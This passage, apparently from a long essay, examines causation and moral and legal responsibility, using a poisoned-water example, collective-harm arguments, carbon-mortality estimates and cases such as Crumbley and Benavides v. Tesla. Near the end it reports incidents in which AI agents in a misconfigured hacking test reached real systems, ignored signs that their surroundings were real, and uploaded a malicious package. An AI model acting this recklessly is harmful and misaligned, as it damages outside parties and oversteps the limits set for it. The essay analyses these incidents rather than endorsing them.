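It also counts many acts as causes even though they made no difference to the outcome. Suppose five units of a chemical will poison a stream and seven factories each discharge one. No single factory makes a difference, because the other six would have poisoned the stream without it. But each factory's unit is a necessary part of some set of five that is enough to poison the stream, so all seven factories helped to poison it. That seems right, and it stops each factory from excusing itself by blaming the other six.

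Chance is a harder problem for the NESS test. If a release is a matter of real chance, running the faulty stage is never enough to produce one. Even given every condition at the plant on the morning of a release, there was still a 99.9% chance of safe water. If the test is applied strictly, running the stage therefore never counts as a cause of a release or a death.

### Causes that raise probabilities

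Probabilistic theories of causation drop the demand for sufficiency. In their simplest form, C causes E if E is more likely when C happens than when it does not:

P(E | C) > P(E | not C)

The fault raises each resident's chance of dying of the illness in a given year from 1 in a million to about 1.365 in a million.

A raised probability is not enough by itself. When the needle of a barometer falls, a storm becomes more likely, but the needle does not bring the storm. Low air pressure causes both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in a book published after his death in 1956, dealt with this through what he called *screening off*. Once the pressure is known, the barometer adds nothing:

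P(storm | low pressure and low reading) = P(storm | low pressure)

On his definition, a cause comes before its effect and raises the effect's probability, and no event earlier than or simultaneous with the cause screens it off from the effect. *Probabilistic Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that Patrick Suppes independently reached an equivalent definition in 1970. *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality* (Suppes 1984) distinguishes prima facie, spurious and genuine causes. A high death rate in cities with faulty treatment plants would make the faults a prima facie cause, but they might be a spurious one if those cities were also poorer and poverty explained the deaths.

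The theory faces counterexamples in both directions. Deborah Rosen gave the classic example of a cause that makes its effect *less* likely. In Hitchcock's version, from *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, a golfer slices her drive badly to the right, but the ball hits a tree trunk, bounces back and rolls into the hole. The slice made a hole-in-one less likely, yet it caused this one. Beebee (1998), in *Do causes raise the chances of effects?*, discusses a version in which a squirrel kicks a well-struck ball away from the hole and into a tree, and only some philosophers count the kick as a cause.

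Hitchcock answers that a causal claim compares an event with some alternative. The slice lowered the chance of a hole-in-one compared with a clean shot, but raised it compared with not swinging at all. People who say that the ball went in *despite* the slice are comparing it with a clean shot. The same choice of comparison made the railway case difficult.

The opposite counterexample is harder to answer. Two gunmen shoot independently at a Ming vase, and each has a 50% chance of hitting it. The first man hits and the second misses. The second man did not break the vase, even though his shot raised the chance that it would break from 50% to 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75%.

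Schaffer has a fairy-tale version in which the evidence is harder to see. Merlin casts a spell with a 50% chance of turning the king and the prince into frogs. Morgana casts one with a 50% chance of turning the prince and the queen into frogs. The king and the prince become frogs, but the queen does not. Morgana's spell made the prince's fate more likely, but it evidently failed, because otherwise the queen would be a frog too. The water company's releases leave no such trace. If they also turned the water brown, a death on a day of clear water would be easy to explain.

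### Lewis on chancy causation

David Lewis, the best-known defender of the idea that causes are events that make a difference, extended his theory to chance in 1986 by comparing chances across possible worlds. Suppose C and E both happen. E depends causally on C if, without C, the chance of E would have been far lower than it actually was just after C. C is a cause of E if a chain of such dependences leads from C to E.

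Suppose a resident dies on the day of a release, and that victims die at once. Running the stage raised the chance of a release that day from zero to 1 in 1,000. The release then raised this resident's chance of dying of the illness that day from about 1 in 365 million to just over 1 in a million, a factor of more than 300. Both increases are large, so running the stage caused the death. That morning the chance that the company would kill this resident was only 1 in a billion, but on Lewis's account even an extremely unlikely effect can have a cause. The company therefore cannot deny that it caused the death on the ground that the death was so unlikely.

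Lewis's theory gives the wrong answer on days without a release. Suppose the fault were much worse and caused a release on half of all days. Each morning, running the stage would then multiply every resident's chance of dying of the illness that day by more than 180. Now suppose a resident dies of the illness from one of its ordinary causes on a day when the water was clean. Her chance of dying would have been far lower if the company had closed the stage, so Lewis's condition is met and the theory implies that the company caused her death. But the company, like the gunman who missed, only raised the chance of a death that something else caused.

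Luke Fenton-Glynn's 2017 account, which *Probabilistic Causation* sets out in simplified form, avoids this by taking into account what happened after the act. A shot may raise the chance that the vase will break, but a shot followed by a miss does not. Similarly, running the stage without a release does not raise anyone's chance of dying. This solution works only if the description of the case includes whether a release occurred. Otherwise, the company again counts as the cause of every death from the illness.

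No theory of this kind has won general acceptance. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, argues against the whole probabilistic approach. Lewis also had to accept that people cause far more deaths than they suppose. In a passage quoted by Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, he was sure he had "caused ever so many people to die". He meant mainly that ordinary acts have consequences that continue for generations. He hoped he had never *killed* anyone, because killing requires a causal link that would have survived small changes in circumstances. A man who delays a stranger by asking the time, so that a bus hits her a minute later, has caused her death without killing her. Releasing poison into a city's drinking water is much closer to killing.

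### "It causes deaths" and "it caused this death"

It is easy to confuse the claim that the water company's process causes deaths with the claim that it caused a particular death, such as Mrs Ahmed's in March. Hitchcock (1993) gives the parallel examples "smoking causes cancer" and "Harry's smoking caused him to develop lung cancer". Philosophers call the first kind of claim general causation and the second actual causation, and they disagree about whether a single theory can cover both.

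The general claim can be true of a population without being true of everyone in it. John Dupré imagined a rare gene that makes smokers who carry it less likely to get lung cancer. Its discovery would hardly lead anyone to stop saying that smoking causes lung cancer. The particular claim can also be false of someone who was at greater risk. *Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation* gives the example of a smoker with heart disease. Smoking may have raised his risk, but something else may have caused his coronary.

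The company's records establish the general claim about as well as anything could, but they show nothing about Mrs Ahmed. The general claim is enough to show that the company needed a good reason to keep the stage running, and probably enough to blame it for not having one. Compensation for her death, or a conviction for it, ordinarily requires proving the particular claim, and courts have had to devise special rules for cases where nobody can.

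Sometimes there may be no fact to prove. Hitchcock compares two lotteries. Maria and Lucinda each buy a ticket and agree to share any winnings. Maria's ticket wins, so there is a fact about whose dollar bought it. Desmond and James put their dollars on the counter together and buy two tickets in both names. One ticket wins, but there is no fact about whose dollar paid for it.

A mouse receives two chemicals that each raise its chance of developing a stomach tumour, and a tumour develops. Either one of the chemicals produced it, as with Maria's ticket, or both only raised its probability, as with the two men's dollars. The philosopher Paul Humphreys takes the second view. After the chemicals have contributed to the chance, he says, "nothing else causal happens", and the tumour either appears or it doesn't. Hitchcock thinks this is clearly right about some cases and clearly wrong about others.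 If two people pull on a rope and it snaps, it would be silly to ask which of them really broke it. The question does make sense for the gunmen, because one bullet hit the vase.

So the answer for the water company depends on how the poison works. In the worked example, each release kills one resident, and either the poison killed Mrs Ahmed or it did not. As with the bullets, there is a fact about which is true, though nobody knows it. Suppose instead that each release slightly weakens everybody, and the illness then strikes by pure chance, with one extra death expected per release. The expected harm is the same. But if Mrs Ahmed dies after a release, her death is like the broken rope. The poison and the ordinary causes both contributed to her chance of dying, and perhaps no further fact makes her a victim of one rather than the other.

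Another question is what would have happened to her if the company had repaired the stage. Lewis thought that, in a world with real chance, the most that is true is that she would have had a certain chance of dying. He rejected the view that she either would have lived or would have died anyway, even if nobody can find out which. Robert Stalnaker, who developed a rival theory of statements about what would have happened, held that she either would have died or would not, though it may be indeterminate which. On both views, even an investigator with perfect instruments could not always determine whether she would have died.

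Hitchcock points out that this is awkward for tort law. A chemical might raise the objective chance of a birth defect that also occurs naturally. American courts assume that the chemical either caused a given child's defect or did not, and perhaps they can assume this only because they treat the probability as a measure of ignorance. If the chance is real, they may be demanding proof of something that does not exist. The worry has limits, since poisons leave molecules in particular cells and much of the uncertainty in real cases is ordinary ignorance. But a company shouldn't be better off because its poison works by raising everyone's risk. If no fact links the poison to any particular death, that is a reason to hold the company responsible for the increase in risk.

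### One purchase among many

The company alone decides whether the stage runs, but many harms come from millions of people whose individual acts seem to make no difference. A shopper who buys a chicken knows that the bird is already dead and that one sale will hardly affect the farm.

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) answers with an expected-harm calculation. Suppose the butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for another crate each time he has sold 25. For 24 customers out of 25, buying a chicken changes nothing. The remaining customer triggers an order for 25 more birds. A shopper who does not know how many the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of being that customer:

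(1/25 × 25) + (24/25 × 0) = 1 bird

The expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is raised, as if the farmer raised each bird to order. The size of the crate makes no difference, because with crates of a thousand, each purchase would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering an order for a thousand more. If raising and killing the birds is wrong, the shopper cannot excuse herself by saying that she probably changed nothing. Nor can the water company excuse what it does on any given day by saying that it probably made no difference.

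Mark Budolfson replied in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response* (2019) that real supply chains have slack at each layer, which can absorb a small change in sales before it reaches the farm. Shops throw food away, wholesalers hold stock, and farmers plan months ahead from rough forecasts.

Kagan's arithmetic can still hold when a shop's ordering has slack. Suppose a shop keeps the same weekly order until sales fall 100 birds below normal, and then cuts the order by 100. If a shopper's decision is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, she has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing an order of 100 birds, so the expected effect is still one bird. But a steady shop's sales stay close to normal and seldom fall far enough for the manager to cut the order. If the chance of being the decisive customer is 1 in 10,000, the expected effect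 is 100/10,000, or one hundredth of a bird. Budolfson is right that dividing the total effect by the number of shoppers can badly overstate the effect one shopper should expect to have.

The slack cannot absorb everything, though. If a thousand customers gave up chicken for good, the shop would eventually order fewer birds. A shopper who doesn't know how close the shop is to changing its order therefore has some reason to use the average effect of each customer's decision. Steven McMullen and Matthew Halteman make a similar case in *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2019), arguing that modern supply chains respond to demand more closely than Budolfson allows. In *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), the agricultural economists F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated that giving up a pound of chicken reduces production by about 0.76 pounds. The reduction is less than a pound because lower demand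 brings down the price, which leads other people to buy more.

That figure is an average from market data, so Budolfson could still be right about a particular shop whose manager never changes the order. But it suggests that for most shoppers, who know nothing about the shop's ordering, one bird is a much better guess than none. Brian Hedden also defends the expected-value approach to such cases in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (2020).

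Kagan also claimed that every case of this kind must contain a trigger. Derek Parfit had described ten thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand wounded men dying of thirst. Each pint, shared equally, gives every man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. Kagan replied that the men end up feeling better, so some pint must make a noticeable difference to someone. Julia Nefsky objected in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that this does not follow, because "less thirsty" may be vague, like "bald", and no single drop need change how a man feels.

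Nefsky's own solution, in *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017), is to distinguish helping to bring about an outcome from making a difference to whether it happens. Roughly, pouring in a pint can help if the men might stay thirsty partly because too few people poured. As long as that is possible, another pint is not superfluous, even if no single pint will determine whether the men stay thirsty. Another pint no longer helps once the cart is certain to be full without it.

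This resembles the NESS test's result for the seven factories, but Nefsky is concerned with reasons for acting beforehand, not with who caused what afterwards. Her account explains why a shopper might have reason to buy something else even if Budolfson's numbers are correct. It is less useful for deciding how strong that reason is. Giving a pint of water is a small sacrifice, but if helping took a week's wages, we would need to know how much unnoticeable help is worth, and it is hard to see how we could work that out without a difference to measure. Expected harm at least provides a way to estimate the strength of the reason.

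#### Deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide

Greenhouse gas emissions are the largest case of this kind. In *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), R. Daniel Bressler estimated the deaths they cause by adding the effect of temperature on death rates to a standard model of the economy and the climate. His central estimate was that each extra tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause 0.000226 deaths by 2100, or one death for every 4,434 tonnes. Three and a half average Americans emit about that many tonnes over their lives.

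On those figures, the water company's 0.365 expected deaths a year equal those from about 1,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly what a hundred average Americans emit in a year.

The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It counts only deaths from changes in temperature, mainly heat, minus the cold deaths that warming prevents, and leaves out floods, storms, crop failures and war. It also assumes that emissions stay high and the world warms by 4.1°C by 2100, and an extra tonne does more damage in a hotter world. If the world instead stops emitting carbon dioxide by 2050, Bressler's figure falls by about half, to roughly one death per 9,300 tonnes. His range for the high-emissions path runs from 0.000678 deaths per tonne down to minus 0.000171, because in the most favourable studies warming prevents more deaths than it causes.

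Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt (2023), in *Quantifying Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions in Human Deaths to Guide Energy Policy*, used a much rougher method. They assumed that burning a trillion tonnes of carbon would warm the world by about 2°C and eventually kill about a billion people, or one person per thousand tonnes of carbon. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so their estimate is one death per 3,700 tonnes of the gas, close to Bressler's central figure. This agreement supports Bressler's figure less than it seems to, because Pearce and Parncutt include hunger and other causes of death that Bressler leaves out, and they offer their number only as an order of magnitude.

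These figures are averages, and do not mean that the 4,434th tonne kills someone while the others are harmless. The weather is so sensitive to small disturbances that one family's emissions may shift the timing of a heatwave decades later, killing some people and sparing others. John Broome argued in *Against Denialism* (2019) that this unpredictability is no excuse, because emissions still do harm in expectation. A driver who emits four tonnes a year adds about 0.0009 expected deaths on Bressler's central figure, slightly less than the water company adds in a day. She may have better reasons for driving than the company has for not repairing its fault, but she cannot excuse her emissions on the grounds that nobody will ever be able to identify a victim.

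## Outcomes that arrive through other people or machines

If ordinary people cause as many deaths as David Lewis thought, causing a death can't be enough to make someone answer for it. Suppose the water company sends an engineer to inspect its faulty stage every morning, and one day she slips on a stair that is in good condition and breaks her wrist. She would not have been there if the company had repaired the fault, so its failure to repair it is a but-for cause of her injury. But her injury has little to do with why the company should have repaired the fault.

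Courts limit responsibility for consequences based partly on the kind of harm that happened and partly on whether someone else chose to bring it about. Someone else's choice matters most when a company's product harms people only after a user, a criminal or an automated system has done something with it.

### Harms inside and outside the risk

Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". In one of its examples, a hunter hands his loaded shotgun to a friend's young daughter. If she shoots somebody, he is liable, because that danger made it careless to give her the gun. If she drops it and breaks her toe, he is not liable. Similarly, the poisoning of a resident results from the risk that the water company should have removed, but the injury to the engineer's wrist does not.

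The foreseeability test from the first *Wagon Mound* case often gives the same result. The oil that escaped into Sydney Harbour foreseeably fouled the dock company's slipways, but the company could not recover for the fire because it was unforeseeable. The two tests can give different results, though. If someone hands a child a loaded gun, she may foreseeably drop it on her foot, but that risk isn't why people keep loaded guns away from children.

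Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, reject the rule. They trace it to *Gorris v Scott*, an 1874 English case about sheep washed off a ship in a storm. A statute required the shipowner to put the animals in separate pens, which would arguably have saved them. The owner of the sheep still lost the case, because Parliament had required pens to stop the spread of disease.

One of Hurd and Moore's objections is that negligence depends on all the risks of an act combined. A mother driving at 65 miles an hour keeps looking away from the road to choose a cassette for the children. The risks to her passengers, other drivers, hitchhikers and animals may each be too small to require her to pull over, but together they are large enough. If she then hits another car, it would be absurd to excuse her because the risk of that particular collision was too small alone. Hurd and Moore conclude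 that every risk counts, and that the rule therefore excludes nothing, because any harm that happens must have been one of those risks.

Someone defending the rule could ask whether the careless part of the conduct made this harm more likely. That test works for the toe, since an unloaded shotgun is just as heavy, but not for the sheep or the engineer, who were in more danger because of what the defendant failed to do.

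Hurd and Moore also object that the answer depends on how one describes the risk. A man winds someone else's antique clock too tightly. A passing driver sees him through the window, is so distracted that he loses control, and crashes into the clock owner's parked car. The damage to the car falls within the risk if the risk is described as "damage to the owner's property", but not if it is described as "damage to the owner's clock". Both descriptions are accurate, and Hurd and Moore suspect that lawyers choose between them after deciding who ought to pay.

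The best reply is to settle the description of the risk before the accident, by asking why anyone would have insisted on the precaution. People warn each other not to overwind clocks because it could damage the clocks. Some cases are still hard. Suppose contaminated water makes a bus driver collapse at the wheel, and the bus hits a cyclist from another city who never drank the water. Her injury falls outside the risk if the risk is described as "poisoning customers", but inside it if the risk is described as "injuries from poisoned water". It seems right to include her, because one reason for keeping poison out of the water is that other people depend on those who drink it.

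Most of the company's victims die of contaminated water, the harm the company predicted in its records, so their cases don't raise this difficulty. Deployers who have estimated a harm in advance can rarely say it was of a kind they didn't expect, so they are more likely to blame somebody else.

### When another person makes the final choice

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of such cases in *Causation in the Law* (1959). A man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he has caused the forest fire. Suppose instead that the flames are dying when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them. Hart and Honoré say that the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not, although in both cases the forest would not have burned without the cigarette.

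On their view, a free, informed and deliberate act breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the harm. An act is not fully free if it is done under threat, in self-defence or by reflex, and it is not informed if the person doesn't know what they are dealing with. That explains why Shepherd was liable for the squib, since Willis only threw it on to protect himself and the stallholder.

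The House of Lords applied this view strictly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Simon Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the Lords quashed the conviction, ruling that supplying a drug is never manslaughter if a "fully-informed and responsible adult" freely chooses to take it. Kennedy remained guilty of supplying heroin.

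It makes no difference that such deaths are foreseeable. A dealer who sells thousands of doses may know as well as the water company does that somebody will die, and *Kennedy* would still protect him from a manslaughter conviction for the death of any informed adult who injects. The water company could not use the same defence, because its customers do not know about the fault when they choose to drink. Even if the company announced it, drinking the only water in the house would hardly be a free choice.

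The earlier case of *R v Pagett* (1983) had the opposite result. David Pagett held a pregnant sixteen-year-old, Gail Kinchen, in front of him as a shield while he fired a shotgun at police officers. They fired back and killed her. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter, reasoning that the officers had acted reasonably in defending themselves and doing their duty. This fits Hart and Honoré's account, because Pagett had forced the officers' choice on them.

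Their account has more trouble when someone should have guarded against another person's free and deliberate act. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely and deliberately, yet the Court of Appeal made the decorator pay, because the purpose of locking a door is to keep thieves out.

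The *Restatement* generalises this reasoning. Under section 19, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably permits or combines with another person's misconduct. Under section 34, when an independent act also causes the harm, defendants remain liable for harms within the risks that made their conduct wrongful. So someone whose job was to prevent a later act, even a crime, can still be liable when that act causes harm.

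Suppose the water company's fault releases poison only when a night operator ignores an alarm, and operators ignore it one night in a thousand. The expected harm is the same as before, and the company knows about the operators, so their carelessness is part of the danger it chose to leave in place. A terrorist who breaks through a well-guarded fence and opens the valve is not part of that danger, but would be if the company had left the gate open.

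*Kennedy* and the *Restatement* are easier to reconcile than they look. Bosque chose to take the risk that killed him, whereas the householder did not choose to be burgled. Criminal courts also have good reason to be stricter than civil courts about whose act counts as a killing. But American prosecutors have recently won homicide convictions against people who did not fire the gun, did not want anyone shot and had not planned anything with the shooter.

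### The Crumbley convictions

On 30 November 2021, a 15-year-old shot and killed four fellow students at Oxford High School in Michigan and wounded six other students and a teacher. He pleaded guilty to first-degree murder. In 2024, separate juries convicted his parents, Jennifer and James Crumbley, of involuntary manslaughter. According to Berg, in *Michigan Court of Appeals won't hear Oxford shooter's parents' appeals separately*, these were the first American manslaughter convictions of parents for a mass shooting by their child.

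The parents had first tried to stop the trials by arguing that their son's decision broke the chain of causation. The Michigan Court of Appeals rejected that argument in *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley* (Murray, 2023), which sets out the evidence.

In March 2021, Jennifer's son sent her messages about clothes flying off a shelf and a demon throwing bowls. She told others he was lonely after losing his best friend, his dog and a grandparent. The day after James bought a 9mm pistol, she took her son to a shooting range and described the gun online as his "new X-mas present". When the school left her a message saying he had been looking up ammunition in class, she told him she wasn't angry and that he had to learn not to get caught.

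James bought the pistol four days before the shooting, with his son present. Police later found the household's gun locks still in their packaging. The boy had messaged a friend that he had asked his parents for medical help, that James had given him some pills and told him to "suck it up", and that Jennifer had laughed. Neither parent seems to have seen those messages. All 21 written pages of the boy's journal mentioned plans for a school shooting. His parents knew he kept a journal, but prosecutors had no evidence that they had read it.

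On the morning of the shooting, both parents saw photographs of a mathematics worksheet on which their son had drawn a gun and a bleeding figure and written "Blood everywhere" and "Help me". A school counsellor asked them to take him for treatment that day. Jennifer said they had to go back to work, and James did not disagree. Neither told the school about the gun, looked in the boy's backpack or went home to check that the gun was there. They left shortly before eleven, and he began shooting about two hours later.

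The appeal court found the but-for test easy to satisfy, because a jury could conclude that the four students would have lived if the parents had not bought the gun, had locked it up, or had taken their son home. The harder issue was whether the son's decision to kill relieved the parents of responsibility. In Michigan, intentional wrongdoing by someone else usually relieves an earlier wrongdoer, but Murray explained that this is because it is usually unforeseeable. Here a jury could find that the son's act was foreseeable. The parents only had to foresee that their son might shoot someone that day, not that he would commit a mass shooting.

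Murray contrasted the Crumbleys' case with one from 1878, in which a man punched another to the ground and a horse then jumped on or kicked the victim, killing him. Michigan's Supreme Court overturned the manslaughter conviction because the attacker had no connection with the horse. The Crumbleys had supplied the gun, left their son's condition untreated and kept him at school. The court in their case doubted whether their son's acts were separate enough from theirs to count as "intervening".

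This reasoning differs from Hart and Honoré's. For them, a free act breaks the causal chain even if everybody foresaw it, whereas in Michigan it does so only if it was unforeseeable. It is hard to reconcile the two by arguing that a disturbed 15-year-old was not acting freely, because the state had accepted his plea to premeditated murder. It seems better to accept that he and his parents could both be responsible for the same deaths, and that blaming him does not reduce the blame his parents can bear.

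Even with those warnings, the chance that he would shoot someone that day may have been well below one half. The parents' conduct was still very bad, because looking in a backpack would have taken a minute and the possible harm was enormous. The Massachusetts court reasoned the same way about the locked doors at the Cocoanut Grove. Critics can fairly worry about hindsight, since many families have a troubled teenager and a gun in the house, and almost none of them will face a shooting like this. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) shared that concern and tied its ruling to the unusual facts. It was deciding only whether the case could go to trial, and a separate opinion called legal causation a difficult question.

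Both parents received sentences of 10 to 15 years. In June 2025 the trial judge denied them new trials, although she found that prosecutors had wrongly failed to disclose agreements with two important witnesses (Associated Press, *Judge: No new trials for school shooter's parents despite prosecutors' acts*, 2025). Jennifer argues on appeal that she had no legal duty to control her son and prevent his crimes (CBS News, *Jennifer Crumbley asks appeals court to throw out her involuntary manslaughter convictions*). The Court of Appeals then refused to separate her case from her husband's. Both appeals still appear to be undecided.

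The victims' families also sued school staff, and lost. A Michigan appeal court stressed that the teenager himself had "made the definite and premeditated decision" to bring the gun, Michigan Public (2024) reported. The state's highest court ended the claims in May 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan court ends effort to sue Oxford school staff* (2025). The teenager's decision protected the staff but not his parents, who were convicted of manslaughter, because the legal tests differ. Michigan gives public employees immunity unless their gross negligence was *the* proximate cause of the injury, meaning the most immediate and direct one, while a manslaughter defendant need only be *a* proximate cause.

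Other prosecutors have followed Michigan's example. In 2026 a Georgia judge sentenced Colin Gray to 15 years for second-degree murder and other crimes, after his son killed four people at Apalachee High School with a rifle Gray had given him. Prosecutors said Gray gave him the gun months after police asked him to restrict the boy's access to firearms. According to Hits FM's *Father sentenced to 15 years in prison in Georgia high school shooting*, the judge told Gray that he had not intended these crimes and that his acts differed from his son's "malignant heart". But such prosecutions don't always succeed. Maxwell (2026), in *Grosse Pointe mother appeals dismissal of involuntary manslaughter case*, reports that a Michigan judge dismissed a manslaughter case against the mother of a teenage driver who had killed an 18-year-old. The victim's mother is appealing.

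### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike the Crumbleys, who knew the person who would do the harm, a manufacturer usually knows only that some of its customers will misuse the product. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

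McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family. They also sued Tesla, and in August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to the company. Insurance Journal reports that Tesla's bill was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two figures are Tesla's third of the compensation:

($19.5 million + $23.1 million) ÷ 0.33 ≈ $129 million

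$19.5 million + $23.1 million + $200 million = $242.6 million

Tesla would have owed nothing if McGee's carelessness had broken the chain of causation, and might have owed the whole $129 million if his carelessness had been irrelevant. The jury avoided both extremes by dividing the fault. Being able to divide fault is one reason civil courts need the idea of a broken chain less than they once did.

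Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". She refused in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and business groups filed briefs supporting the company in July. The appeal appears to be pending.

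The plaintiffs said the car lacked three safety features: software to prevent McGee from using Autopilot on that road, a camera to check that he was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that these features were not standard in 2019, and that no car on sale then would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's controls. The Chamber adds that more sensitive braking might have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there and caused other collisions. It also fears that companies will leave out new safety features if adding one leads juries to punish them for not adding more.

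The argument from standard practice is weaker than it looks. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with a system that watched the driver through a camera and worked only on mapped highways. Hurd and Moore quote Learned Hand's remark in another shipping case that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. That case was about negligence, whereas the Tesla jury had to decide whether the product was defective. Still, it would be odd if every carmaker could escape responsibility by waiting for the others. The Chamber's point about the accelerator is stronger, because a missing feature matters only if it would have changed what happened to Benavides and Angulo.

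The plaintiffs' lawyer, Adam Boumel, says that Tesla put Autopilot on the road "before it was ready and before it was safe". If he is right, McGee's inattention does not help the company. Drivers who come to rely on a system that steers for them may stop watching the road, and monitoring them with a camera is a precaution against that. McGee's carelessness was then one of the risks that made the design unsafe, just as the risk of theft was the reason for the decorator to lock the door.

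Punitive damages are harder to defend. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, points out that Florida reserves them for intentional misconduct or negligence comparable to manslaughter. It argues that Tesla complied with industry standards, gave repeated warnings and kept improving the system, and that another person bore most of the fault. A Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages over Autopilot in a similar case in 2025, but the jury in this case evidently judged Tesla's conduct more harshly.

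Both briefs also call the $200 million punishment excessive. It is almost five times the compensation Tesla has to pay, but only about one and a half times the victims' total loss. Which comparison is fairer depends on whether punishment should be based on Tesla's share of the harm or on all the harm its conduct risked. The driver's 67% share of responsibility seems a good reason to reduce what Tesla pays in compensation. But it is a poor measure of how reckless Tesla was, because the company made its design decisions before McGee dropped his phone.

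### Can a machine's choice break the chain?

McGee was a person who could be held accountable for what he did. Suppose instead that the water company uses software to control its valves, and on one day in a thousand the software opens the wrong one. The expected harm is still 0.365 deaths a year. Nobody would say that buying an unreliable valve relieved the company of responsibility, and it would be strange if buying unreliable software did.

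Hart and Honoré's reasons do not apply to software either. When the stranger pours petrol on the bracken, a free person has taken over and can be held responsible for the fire. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI system is not a legal person in American tort law. It cannot be sued or pay compensation, so courts have to trace responsibility to a human or a company.

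A machine's behaviour could still matter in the way the horse's did in 1878. The attacker escaped a manslaughter conviction because nobody could have expected what the animal would do, not because it had made a free choice. Similarly, a deployer might argue that a system's action was unforeseeable, or that the resulting harm was outside the risk. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes roughly this distinction. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously, but can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

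#### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause. He started from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can control and sufficiently foresee. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine is responsible for design faults, and the operator for misuse. But a machine that learns can change its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, following rules that no programmer wrote and that nobody may be able to read, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame them if they lack control, and that the machine can't be blamed either.

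Matthias's argument does little to excuse someone who runs a process they know is unsafe. The water company cannot predict which day the poison will escape or whom it will kill, but it knows the rate, and that is enough to require a justification. A deployer who has measured how often a learning system goes wrong is in the same position, even if nobody can explain any single mistake. A deployer who has not measured this still knows that it is releasing an unpredictable system.

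Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just war and robots' killings* (2016) that responsibility for a machine's failures depends on how reliable people require it to be. If they set the standard too low, they are to blame for the failures that follow, but if they set it properly and the machine meets it, a failure may be nobody's fault, as when a well-designed bridge falls in an extraordinary flood. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson denied that such machines inevitably leave a gap in responsibility, because engineers and companies decide how much control to give up, and society can decide whom to hold accountable for that choice.

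Matthias could reply that this blames people for deploying a system rather than for what it did. A company might take every reasonable precaution and still release a system that kills someone in a way no test would have revealed. This reply seems right, but nobody is to blame for a death in a carefully built tunnel either, and the builder may still owe compensation. The responsibility gap is most worrying if a company can widen it by choosing systems it does not understand or by not testing them.

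#### A test that reached real targets

In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by choosing their own sequence of actions, broke into outside organisations' computer systems, as Nguyen and colleagues note. The agents came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic describes four such incidents with its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company was testing how well the models could hack and had told them that their targets were simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

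Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. That may describe their behaviour fairly, but it is no defence for the company. People isolate a hacking test from the internet because the program might attack something real, so the models' choices were part of the risk that isolation is meant to guard against. Anthropic's responsibility therefore depends on how carefully it set up and checked the test. The models' instructions gave them false information about what they were doing, so they seem more like Willis with the squib than the stranger with the petrol, although unlike Willis they also had evidence that should have made them stop.

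American lawmakers have mostly tried to divide responsibility among companies without assigning any to the AI system itself. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law under which courts divide fault between developers and deployers when an automated system has materially influenced a discriminatory decision. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones in federal court.

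### Where jurors put the machine's share

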